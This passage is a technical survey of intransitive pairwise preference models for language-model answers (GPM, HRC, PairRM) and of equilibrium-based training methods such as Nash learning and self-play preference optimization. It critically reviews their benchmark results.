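Cycles on individual prompts largely cancel out when researchers average over many prompts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models with one another and found no cycles in the overall win rates, only small departures from additivity. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat those of Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under additivity, GPT-4-Turbo's answers should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72%. Such departures still matter on leaderboards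 that compare every model with a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank.

A judge can be free of cycles and still be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge that produces a new random ranking every time it runs. Each ranking is transitive but meaningless. They therefore measured both how many cycles a judge produces within one run and how closely its final rankings agree across runs. They tested three models on deciding who should get priority for homelessness services and emergency care. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run.

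## Pairwise preference models for language model answers

A pairwise preference function for language model answers has to work on answers that nobody has compared before, so developers train a network to compute it from the prompt and the answers. One design takes both answers as input together. Another, the General Preference Model (GPM), turns each answer into an embedding and compares the embeddings. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) combines GPM with an ordinary score for each answer.

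| Design | Can represent cycles | Result depends on answer order | Readings for K answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | No | No | K |
| Joint reading | Yes | Yes | up to K(K − 1) |
| GPM | Yes | No | K |
| HRC | Yes | No | K |

The usual argument for the extra flexibility is that cycles are common. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes pooled human judgments and the verdicts of model judges as "routinely intransitive". It cites May's study of preferences among marriage partners, Tversky's study of preferences among gambles, and the cycle rates that Xu and colleagues measured. Only the last concerns language model answers.

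### Reading both answers together

The best-known joint reader is PairRM, which comes from *LLM-Blender* (2023). Its input is the prompt, the first answer and the second answer, with markers between them. The network can represent any pattern of preferences, because its output for one pair doesn't have to be consistent with its outputs for others. It can also compare the texts in detail. If two solutions to a maths problem differ in a single step, a joint reader can compare the two versions of that step directly, while GPM has to embed each solution separately.

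The main drawback is the amount of computation. 100 answers form 4,950 pairs, which take 9,900 runs if the network processes each pair in both orders. *LLM-Blender* offers a method that needs only 99 comparisons. It compares the first two answers, keeps the winner, compares that with the next answer, and so on. If one answer beats all the others, this method always finds it. But in a three-way cycle the last answer always wins, because whichever answer wins the first comparison loses to the third.

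Joint readers are also sensitive to order, because a network that reads text in sequence is not guaranteed to reverse only the sign of the log-odds when the two answers are swapped. Suppose the true log-odds of a over b are 0.5, and the network adds 1.5 in favour of whichever answer comes first. The predicted chance that a is preferred is then 88% when a comes first and 27% when b does. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers the right figure, (2.0 − 1.0)/2 = 0.5, but requires running the network twice.

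Developers shuffle the order of the answers during training to reduce this effect, but it can remain large. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on a test of instruction following with the answers in one order and 29.6 with them in the other. The two scores average about 53, close to chance. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that picked the first answer in more than 99% of judgments when given the same pairs in both orders. To correct for this, the paper adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for position, length, and whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family.

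*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) has the judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and picks a winner at random if the two verdicts disagree. This is fair for a tournament, but it would measure intransitivity poorly because random verdicts often form cycles.

### How GPM compares two answers

Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by having the network read each answer only once. GPM is a sum of disc games whose coordinates come from a language model. It compares answers a and b to a prompt as follows:

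1. The language model reads the prompt with answer a, and separately the prompt with answer b. An added layer, the embedding head, turns each reading into a list of 2k numbers, which are the answer's coordinates in k planes.
2. The model rescales each list to length 1, so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1.
3. A second added layer, the scale gate, reads only the prompt and gives each plane a weight λ of zero or more.
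4. In each plane, the model computes u(a) × v(b) − v(a) × u(b). It multiplies the results by the planes' weights and adds them up.
5. It divides the total by a constant β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1, to get the log-odds of a over b.

In an example with two planes, answer a has coordinates (0.6, 0) in the first and (0.8, 0) in the second, and answer b has (0, 0.6) and (0.64, −0.48). The first plane contributes 0.36 in favour of a, and the second contributes 0.384 in favour of b. If the prompt gives the planes weights of 1 and 0.5, the total is 0.168 and the log-odds are 1.68, so a has an 84% chance of being preferred. With weights of 0.5 and 1, a's chance falls to 12%. Zhang and colleagues hope that the planes will come to represent qualities such as helpfulness or style, whose importance varies with the prompt.

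Training uses the same logarithmic loss as a Bradley-Terry reward model, with GPM's log-odds in place of the score difference. If people preferred a, the loss is 0.17 with the first set of weights and 2.16 with the second. Training adjusts the language model, the embedding head and the gate together to lower the average loss.

Reading the text takes nearly all the computing time, so comparing 100 answers takes about as long as scoring them. Swapping two answers automatically reverses the sign of the log-odds.

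The rescaling in step 2 matters for the benchmark results. With one plane, it puts every answer on a circle of radius 1, so an answer's only free number is its angle. A Bradley-Terry model also has one free number per answer, but a one-plane GPM can represent a cycle. It can also produce a ranking if all the answers lie on a short arc. Because of the division by 0.1, an angle of 6 degrees between two answers is enough for log-odds of about 1 when the plane's weight is 1.

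### Adding an explicit score

Like any single disc game, a one-plane GPM cannot represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Huang and colleagues, in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this by giving each answer a separate score r:

log-odds of a over b = C₁ × (r(a) − r(b)) + C₂ × (GPM's weighted sum over planes).

The constants C₁ and C₂ set the balance between the two parts. One language model provides the input for the score, the embedding and the gate, so HRC still processes each answer only once. HRC has the same structure as multidimensional Elo, but a network computes the values.

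Huang and colleagues justify the design with a two-part theorem. First, GPM needs a minimum of two planes to represent a cycle together with an option that beats all its members. Second, for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle that GPM cannot represent together with such an option.

The proof of the second half places the members of a cycle evenly around a circle, with each member's position unchanged from plane to plane. The log-odds of any newcomer against them then follow a sine wave around the circle. A sine wave averages zero, so if the cycle has enough members, the newcomer must lose to some of them.

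This rules out only one way of arranging the points, but according to the theorem, every arrangement fails. The same cycle fits in a single plane if the radius of its circle is multiplied by the square root of the number of planes. That leaves a second plane free for the option that beats all the others, and the proof of the theorem's first half uses such a layout.

The bound that Rajkumar and colleagues proved does imply a weaker claim, that with enough options, any fixed number of planes fails to represent some pattern of wins and losses. Such a pattern must contain cycles, because a ranking fits in one plane. But this limits HRC too, since its cyclic part also has a fixed number of planes. The score adds a guarantee that if HRC can represent a cycle, it can also represent an option that beats every member of the cycle, by giving that option a high enough score. This guarantee depends on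 the settings, because Huang and colleagues clip the scores to a fixed range to keep training stable.

### A cyclic part that contains a ranking

HRC's two parts correspond to a ranking and a cyclic remainder only if the embeddings average zero in every plane. Huang and colleagues checked this for a model with about 2 billion parameters and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore include some of the ranking.

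How much it could have picked up follows from the formula. Write m for the average embedding, and let a − m and b − m be the embeddings after subtracting it. The plane's contribution then splits exactly into

(contribution of a − m and b − m) + t(a) − t(b), where t(a) = u(a) × v(m) − v(a) × u(m).

The term t is an ordinary score. With the measured average, it can lie between −0.53 and 0.53, so the scores of two answers can differ by up to about 1.05. The whole plane can contribute at most 1 before weighting. The supposedly cyclic part could therefore be largely a second ranking, so its size does not measure intransitivity unless someone subtracts the average first.

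### Tests on constructed cycles

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues constructed cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on four attributes. The ratings below for three answers about an arts centre in Mississippi give an example.

| | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
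| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

Preferences form a cycle when, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. The researchers made four datasets of such cycles, each using three of the four attributes and containing 216 to 363 examples. They trained a 2B model on each dataset for 50 passes.

| Attributes in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
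|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

If all three comparisons in a cycle count equally, a score-based model can get at most 66.7% right, and a ranking chosen at random would average 50%. On three of the four datasets, Bradley-Terry comes within about 5 percentage points of the best possible ranking. Zhang and colleagues say that it performs like random guessing, but this is true only of the fourth.

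GPM's perfect score confirms that a trained network can represent these cycles as well as the theory allows, but it is weaker evidence that GPM could predict cycles in new answers. The researchers measured accuracy on the training dataset, although they say the comparison pairs were different. The network also made 50 passes through a few hundred examples, which gave it plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

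The cycles are also artificial, because the experimenter chooses which attribute decides each pair. Applying one fixed weighting of the attributes to all three pairs would produce a ranking. With equal weights, for example, C beats A and A beats B. Choosing different attributes for the pairs can even reverse the cycle with the same ratings: B beats A on truthfulness, A beats C on honesty, and C beats B on helpfulness.

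Zhang and colleagues argue that answers like these could produce a cycle without any change of criteria. Some evaluators might prefer A to B for its accuracy, others B to C because C describes a different institution, and others C to A because C is more thorough. A group cycle could plausibly arise this way, but Zhang and colleagues do not report asking evaluators to compare the three answers.

Huang and colleagues extended the test by adding a fourth answer that beats the other three. Of the six comparisons in each set, three involve the best answer and three form the cycle, so a ranking can get at most five right, or 83%. GPM and HRC both learned in two stages. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as they identified the best answer, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster than a two-plane GPM and ended with higher accuracy. A one-plane GPM failed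 to learn the cycle.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers in conversation, safety and reasoning. The table shows the best result each group reported for each kind of model, using the same two base language models.

| | 2B base model | 8B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.85 | 90.56 |
| GPM (Zhang and colleagues) | 82.29 | 91.90 |
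| Bradley-Terry (Huang and colleagues) | 79.76 | 90.46 |
| GPM (Huang and colleagues) | 80.99 | 91.14 |
| HRC (Huang and colleagues) | 82.20 | 91.99 |

In the original experiment, GPM raised the 2B model's score by 7.4 points and the 8B model's by 1.3. The retest is the closest thing to a replication, and in it the 2B gain shrank to 1.2 points. Nearly all of the change came from the Bradley-Terry baseline. The one-plane and two-plane GPMs scored 80.33 and 80.43 in the first experiment and 80.99 and 80.79 in the second, while Bradley-Terry rose by almost 5 points. (The original 82.29 came from a three-plane GPM, which the retest did not include.)

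One possible reason for the better baseline is that Huang and colleagues gave all three models the same training settings, including the division by 0.1. Zhang and colleagues tuned that constant for GPM, but the Bradley-Terry loss they describe does not include it. Dividing by 0.1 makes a model's raw outputs ten times larger, which may help the model learn faster if those outputs are small.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder benchmark, in which the model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Huang and colleagues report these averages across its six domains:

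| | 2B base model | 8B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, one plane | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, two planes | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, one plane | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, two planes | 57.12 | 70.67 |

On the 8B model, GPM is level with Bradley-Terry, and HRC is 0.85 points ahead. The domains contain a few hundred prompts or fewer, so each average has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, though comparing two models on the same prompts is somewhat more precise. On the 8B model, one-plane HRC gained nearly 4 points on factuality and on staying on topic, and lost more than 4 on maths.

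Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties domain, where several answers are equally correct and all of them should rank above the wrong ones. HRC scored 74.51 there with the 8B model, against 73.53 for Bradley-Terry. All the Ties scores they report are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that the scores are plain accuracy on 102 prompts and that HRC got only one more prompt right than Bradley-Terry.

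### Cycles, capacity or training details

These benchmarks can hardly reward a model for representing cycles. RewardBench has one pair of answers per prompt, and scores can fit any set of separate pairs perfectly. In RewardBench 2, the correct answers should beat the wrong ones, which a ranking can express. Even the Ties domain needs only scores that put all the correct answers close together and above the rest.

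Learning about cycles could still help indirectly if the training data contained them, but both groups trained on the collection behind *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which probably contains none because it consists of separate pairs of answers. Developers who collect richer data may also remove cycles before training, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests combining its dataset with intransitive models as future work.

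Extra capacity does not explain the results well either. A one-plane GPM has no more free numbers per answer than Bradley-Terry, apart from the weight it derives from the prompt, yet it accounted for 5.5 of the 7.4 points gained in the original 2B experiment. Adding planes did not steadily improve the score. With the 2B model, GPMs with one to four planes scored 80.33, 80.43, 82.29 and 81.00.

That leaves details such as the prompt weights, the limit on the size of the log-odds, and the training settings. Their effects are about as large as the gains in question. Removing the unit-length rule from the two-plane HRC raised its 8B average on *RewardBench 2* from 70.67 to 71.25, higher than any result for the full model.

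Bradley-Terry models also do well with better tuning or better data. *Skywork-Reward* tried several training losses and found the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss best on average. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an 8B Bradley-Terry model from the same team scores 93.1 on RewardBench and 71.8 on RewardBench 2. Both scores are slightly above HRC's. An 8B Bradley-Terry model trained on the newer dataset scores 96.4 and 84.1. Better data added over 12 points on RewardBench 2, the harder benchmark, while HRC's cyclic part added less than one.

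A more direct test would compare GPM with a version whose embeddings must all lie on the same side of a line through the origin. That version would keep the prompt weights and the limit on the log-odds, but with one plane it could not represent a cycle. If it scored as well as the original, cycles could not explain the gain. Researchers could also count how often a trained GPM predicts a cycle among the four answers to a RewardBench 2 prompt, and have people judge the same pairs.

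### Training language models with GPM and HRC

Developers mainly want preference models as a guide for training, so both groups also trained language models with them. Zhang and colleagues started from an 8B Llama 3 model and used two related methods, SPPO and their own GPO. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers that do best against the others more likely. AlpacaEval then measures how often a judge, GPT-4-Turbo, prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. After three rounds, the results were:

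| Training method and size of preference model | Win rate, Bradley-Terry / GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry / GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 17% |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 22% |
| GPO, 2B | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 20% |
| GPO, 8B | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 65% |

In every comparison, GPM has a higher plain win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. Much of GPM's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from longer answers. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the GPO model trained with the 8B GPM scored 7.54, compared with 8.03 for the untrained model.

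Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on AlpacaEval. With 2B preference models, the length-controlled win rate was 40.3% for GPM and 40.1% for Bradley-Terry, while HRC reached 43.0% with SPPO and 44.8% with a modified method, DSPPO. The differences were much smaller with 8B preference models, where Bradley-Terry reached 40.6%, GPM 41.1% and HRC with DSPPO 41.9%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so gaps of about a point are well within sampling error.

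DSPPO changes the weights of HRC's two parts over time. In round t, it multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round.

| Round | Weight on score | Weight on cyclic part | HRC with DSPPO | Bradley-Terry with SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 40.3% | 37.4% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 | 40.5% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 44.8% | 40.1% |

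With 2B preference models, HRC's length-controlled win rate was already 3 points ahead after a round in which its cyclic part played no role, so the early lead must come from the score. Its final lead was 4.7 points. HRC may have learned a better score because the cyclic part absorbed some of the noise in the data, or doubling the score may have helped by making the preferences more decisive. When the researchers reversed the schedule, so that training began with the cyclic part alone, the 8B result fell from 41.9% to 38.7%.

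Huang and colleagues checked the judge against one human annotator, who agreed with it on 442 of 500 pairs. Two other GPT models, used as judges, ranked Bradley-Terry, GPM and HRC in the same order. The order is therefore less likely to result from one judge's errors, but all the judges assessed the same trained models, so a second training run might give a different order. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, HRC with DSPPO beat Bradley-Terry by 46.8% to 40.9% with 2B preference models, and by 44.7% to 43.7% with 8B ones. On MT-Bench, the 8B version ended at 7.86, slightly below the untrained model's 8.07.

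### GPM in online reinforcement learning

The largest reported gain from GPM comes from *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). The language model writes eight answers to each prompt, and GPM compares them in three planes. Within each plane, the method averages each answer's results against the other seven. It rescales these averages so that each plane has the same spread, then combines them using the prompt's weights. Training makes the answers with the highest combined results more likely.

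An 8B Llama 3 model trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.9% after similar training with a Bradley-Terry reward. Its answers were also about 15% shorter. GPT-4-Turbo was again the judge.

The averaging makes it unlikely that cycles explain this result. Three answers in a perfect cycle all average zero, so training gets no signal from them. At every step, the method reduces each answer to a single number, much as a score would. (The averages do depend on which other answers the model wrote, so an answer's result can change as training proceeds.)

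The results for different numbers of planes support the same conclusion. One plane is enough to represent cycles, but most of the improvement came with additional planes. The method scored 44.2% with one plane, 51.9% with two, 56.5% with three, and 55.7% with six.

Umer and colleagues instead emphasise that separate planes with equal spread make it harder for a language model to exploit its training score, because a gain in one plane has to outweigh any losses in the others. A model trained on a single score tends to exploit whatever affects that score most strongly, such as length. When the researchers used one common rescaling for all three planes, the win rate fell by about 4 points and the answers became over 30% longer. They also used a controller that reduces a plane's weight when it starts to dominate, which accounted for another 3.7 points of win rate by the third pass through the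 training data.

Several ordinary scores, rescaled in the same way, might give the same protection. The experiments did not test this, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from having several dimensions and how much comes from allowing cycles. They also covered only one preference dataset and one set of training prompts.

### Several rankings in place of one cyclic model

Another way to handle apparent cycles is to keep scores but allow more than one set of them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to choices that language models make themselves, for example when they answer ethical questions or stand in for survey respondents. It treats each choice as coming from one of several transitive orderings. Pooling choices from different orderings can produce a cycle, as with the professor's meeting places.

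A mixture of this kind and a model like GPM can predict the same percentage for every pair but have different implications for a developer. If the cycle comes from several groups of users, each with a consistent ranking, a developer could find out which group a user belongs to and give them the answer that group ranks first. GPM's pooled percentages do not contain that information. If individual users have cyclic preferences, dividing them into groups would not remove the cycle.

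## Choosing an option when every option loses to another

When pairwise preferences form a cycle, every option may lose to another, so the preferences may not determine which option to choose from the whole set. For example, every option loses to another if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two |
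|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 10% | – | 60% | 35% |
| C | 70% | 40% | – | 55% |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. It is the natural choice when one exists, but this example has none. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate against the others, here A. Elo would also put A first if every pair played equally often. But C beats A 70% of the time. The Borda winner also depends on which options are in the set. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's average to 50%, and the two copies of C share first place with 53%.

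The two rules can give different winners even without a cycle. In the transitive game that Elo misranks, player 1 is the Condorcet winner and player 2 is the Borda winner.

A cautious person could instead compare each option's worst result. C never wins less than 40% of the time, while A can drop to 30% and B to 10%, so C is the safest single option.

### The equilibrium mixture

A random choice can be safer still. Suppose someone picks A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. Each option then wins exactly half the time against this mixture:

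A: 1/7 × 50% + 2/7 × 90% + 4/7 × 30% = 50%

B: 1/7 × 10% + 2/7 × 50% + 4/7 × 60% = 50%

C: 1/7 × 70% + 2/7 × 40% + 4/7 × 50% = 50%

The equilibrium mixture is a random choice that no single option beats more than half the time. In a three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If B's win rate against C is 10 points above 50%, C's against A is 20 points above and A's against B is 40 points above, then the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4.

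A is the Borda winner but has the smallest weight, so the weights are not ratings of quality. If A improved enough to beat B every time, its weight would fall from 14.3% to 12.5% and C's would rise from 57% to 62.5%, because the mixture would need more of C, which beats A.

An equilibrium mixture exists for any finite set of options. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose an option, possibly at random, and the first player's payoff is the probability that their option wins. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, v, is also the lowest to which the second player can limit them. Because both players face the same game, the highest win rate the second can guarantee is also v, which limits the first to 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, and the highest win rate each can guarantee is 50%.

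If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that option alone. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out another attractive property. If two groups of people have the same equilibrium mixture, merging the groups does not change it.

### Win rates or log-odds as payoffs

The mixture depends on whether the payoffs are win rates or log-odds. With log-odds, the weights in the example become about 0.12 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.64 for C. Every option then has average log-odds of zero against the mixture, but B beats it 51.7% of the time. The 50% guarantee therefore holds only if the payoffs are win rates.

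Log-odds give lopsided results more influence than win rates do. If A's win rate against B rose from 90% to 99%, C's weight would rise from 57% to 62% using win rates, but from 64% to 79% using log-odds.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which scales keep the choice inside the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside it. For tables without exact ties and scales that are continuous at 50%, the two requirements are that a win rate below 50% has a lower payoff than an even match, and that the payoffs for win rates p and 1 − p average to the payoff for an even match. Win rates and log-odds both meet these requirements.

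Using the plain logarithm of the win rate as the payoff can lead to a bad choice. Suppose three options form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time, and all three beat a fourth option, D, 55% of the time. Against an even mixture of the three, each member of the cycle has an average payoff of −1.03, because the logarithm heavily penalizes its 10% win rate against one opponent. D's average is −0.80. The first player's equilibrium choice is then D, even though D loses to each of the other options more often than it wins.

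### Nash averaging for rating agents

Balduzzi and colleagues use the equilibrium mixture to rate game-playing agents. In their method, Nash averaging, the payoffs are the log-odds of one agent beating another, and an agent's rating is its average payoff against the mixture. If there are several equilibrium mixtures, they use the most evenly spread one.

The method removes the distortion that copies cause in Elo. In a perfect 90% cycle, A, B and C each have a weight of one third and a rating of zero. Adding a copy of C gives C and its copy a weight of one sixth each and leaves all the ratings at zero.

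In a game with a Condorcet winner, Nash averaging rates players only by their results against that winner. In the transitive game that Elo misranks, players 2 and 3 each win 45% of their games against player 1, so they get equal ratings, even though player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time.

A small change in one win rate can also change the ratings sharply. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B and B beats C by the same wide margin, while A and C are almost even. If C beats A 50.5% of the time, the mixture is almost half A and half C, and all three ratings are zero. If C's win rate drops to 49.5%, A is the Condorcet winner and gets all the weight, and B's rating falls from 0 to about −1.5. Even after 10,000 games between A and C, the standard error of the win rate would be half a percentage point, so B's rating could easily depend on chance.

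Balduzzi and colleagues extended the method to agents tested on a set of tasks. One side chooses a mixture of agents, and the other chooses the mixture of tasks that is hardest for them. The researchers applied this to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari games. The human player tied for first with the best programs, and they concluded that the programs of the time were not yet better than humans. The programs had appeared to lead because the collection of games happened to suit them.

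All agents with positive weight in an equilibrium have the same rating by construction, so the exact tie is less informative than it looks. The conclusion also depends on the mixture of games an opponent would choose, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a user may care about a different mixture.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already chooses at random, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train it towards the equilibrium mixture. They replace the reward model with a pairwise preference model and look for the language model π that solves

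maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′),

where P(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer from π to one from a rival model π′. They also penalise both models for moving away from a reference model μ, usually the model before training. A constant τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps with a step size η:

1. Blend the current model with the reference by multiplying π(y)^(1−ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) for each answer y and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
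2. Use the preference model to find each answer's win rate against answers drawn from the blend.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the blend by exp(η × its win rate), and rescale again.

In the example, suppose the current model and the reference both give A, B and C equal probability. Against the blend, A wins 56.7% of the time, B 40% and C 53.3%. With η = 1, one round changes their probabilities to 35.5%, 30.1% and 34.4%. A gains most at first because it has the highest win rate. As A becomes more common, C's win rate rises, and C eventually overtakes A. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities settle at about 28%, 20% and 52%. The penalty weakens the guarantee, since C beats this mixture 54% of the time.

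Munos and colleagues prove that the latest version of the model converges to the penalised equilibrium. After T rounds, its distance from that equilibrium, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 80,000 rounds to fall to 0.01, though the model may converge faster.

The proof assumes a table of probabilities for all answers, which is impossible for real text. In practice, the method draws one answer from the current model and one from an approximate blend, then rewards the first according to the preference model's comparison of the two.

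Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries of online posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version trained against a mixture of the current model and the starting model, with a weight of 12.5% on the starting model. It beat a model trained with a reward model 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the version trained against the current model alone and 14.8% for the version trained only against the starting model. The best version also beat each of the other 13 models in the comparison, so it was a Condorcet winner. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with reward-based training was not fair, because the two methods used different learned models of preference.

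### Self-play on win rates

Swamy and colleagues show that one learner is enough to find the equilibrium. If two identical players start with the same probabilities and update against each other, they always remain identical, so there is no need to train the second. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), uses the update

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(η × win rate of y against the current model).

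Training against the latest version can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. SPO avoids this by taking small steps and averaging over all the versions. The individual versions may keep circling the equilibrium, but their average approaches it.

In a test with three options, Swamy and colleagues combined three groups whose members had consistent preferences but whose pooled preferences were cyclic. SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly across a range of group sizes, while training with a reward model typically settled on one option. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot with cyclic preferences over directions, and it moved through full circles over the course of training, as expected. On tasks with random errors in the preferences, SPO matched the reward model on some and did noticeably worse on others, because a reward model averages out some of the errors.

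These experiments did not involve language models. In practice, SPO also returns the single version that does best on validation data, although the proof is about the average of all versions.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods that adapt the idea to text. SPPO updates a language model from measured win rates, while INPO learns from pairs of answers without estimating each answer's win rate.

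Both learn from the model's own answers, so they may never find a good answer that the model rarely produces. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. With a penalty constant of 0.01, INPO could draw roughly 900 million samples and still have a 95% chance of making no real progress towards the equilibrium. Their remedy adds a second model to search for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game. They report that a practical version outperformed the other methods they tested on an 8B Llama 3 model.

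### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) gave both a theoretical algorithm for reaching the equilibrium and a simpler procedure for training language models. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the simpler procedure from its description and tested it on two small models. They published the study in 2026 but ran the experiments in 2024. Each of the three training rounds worked as follows:

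1. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o supplied a sixth.
2. GPT-4o read all six together and gave each a score from 0 to 6.
3. The researchers paired answers scoring at least 5 with answers scoring at least 2 points lower. If the model's own answer beat GPT-4o's, a 1-point gap was enough.
4. They added some pairs from earlier rounds and trained the model on all of them with direct preference optimization (DPO).

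The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o also as the judge.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary DPO on existing data | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

Much of the gain remained when an open-weight model replaced GPT-4o as the rater. The smaller Llama kept 62% of its improvement when Llama 3.1 70B was the rater, and the smaller Mistral kept 82% when Mistral Large was.

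Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure in a separate set of Llama runs.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer scored higher | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
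| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Most of the apparent benefit depends on the correction for length, because the plain win rates are much closer together than the length-controlled ones. The full procedure also produced the longest answers, and Tsai and colleagues had not validated the correction for answers that long. The evidence about reusing earlier pairs is stronger. That version started from a different point than the others, but it also did worse than a run with the same starting point, on plain win rates too.

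Other choices mattered less. Varying the number of answers per prompt from one to seven changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.1 points, and varying the minimum score gap from one to five changed it by at most 2.4 points.

Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once, and GPT-4o was the rater, the judge and one of the two opponents. Part of the gain may therefore come from sounding more like GPT-4o. Answers also became much longer, with Mistral's average rising from 1,375 characters to 7,506.

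The study provides no evidence that equilibrium training handles cycles. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test this, and their procedure was poorly suited to testing it. Because GPT-4o gave each answer a single score, the training pairs from one round could not form a cycle among the answers to a prompt. They also evaluated individual versions of the model, but the theoretical guarantee applies to an equal mixture of all versions. The results therefore mainly support repeated training on fresh, well-rated answers.

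### The cost of guarding against the worst case

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) objects that an equilibrium is designed for an adversarial opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model. In the example, always choosing A wins 57% of the time against an opponent that picks A, B and C equally often, while the equilibrium mixture wins 50%. But against an opponent that always picks C, the mixture still wins 50% of the time, while A wins only 30%.

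Whether the protection is worth 7 points depends on who chooses the alternatives. A company whose competitors can design answers to beat its own is close to the worst case. If users compare its answers with a known range of alternatives, the average win rate against that range is the better target.

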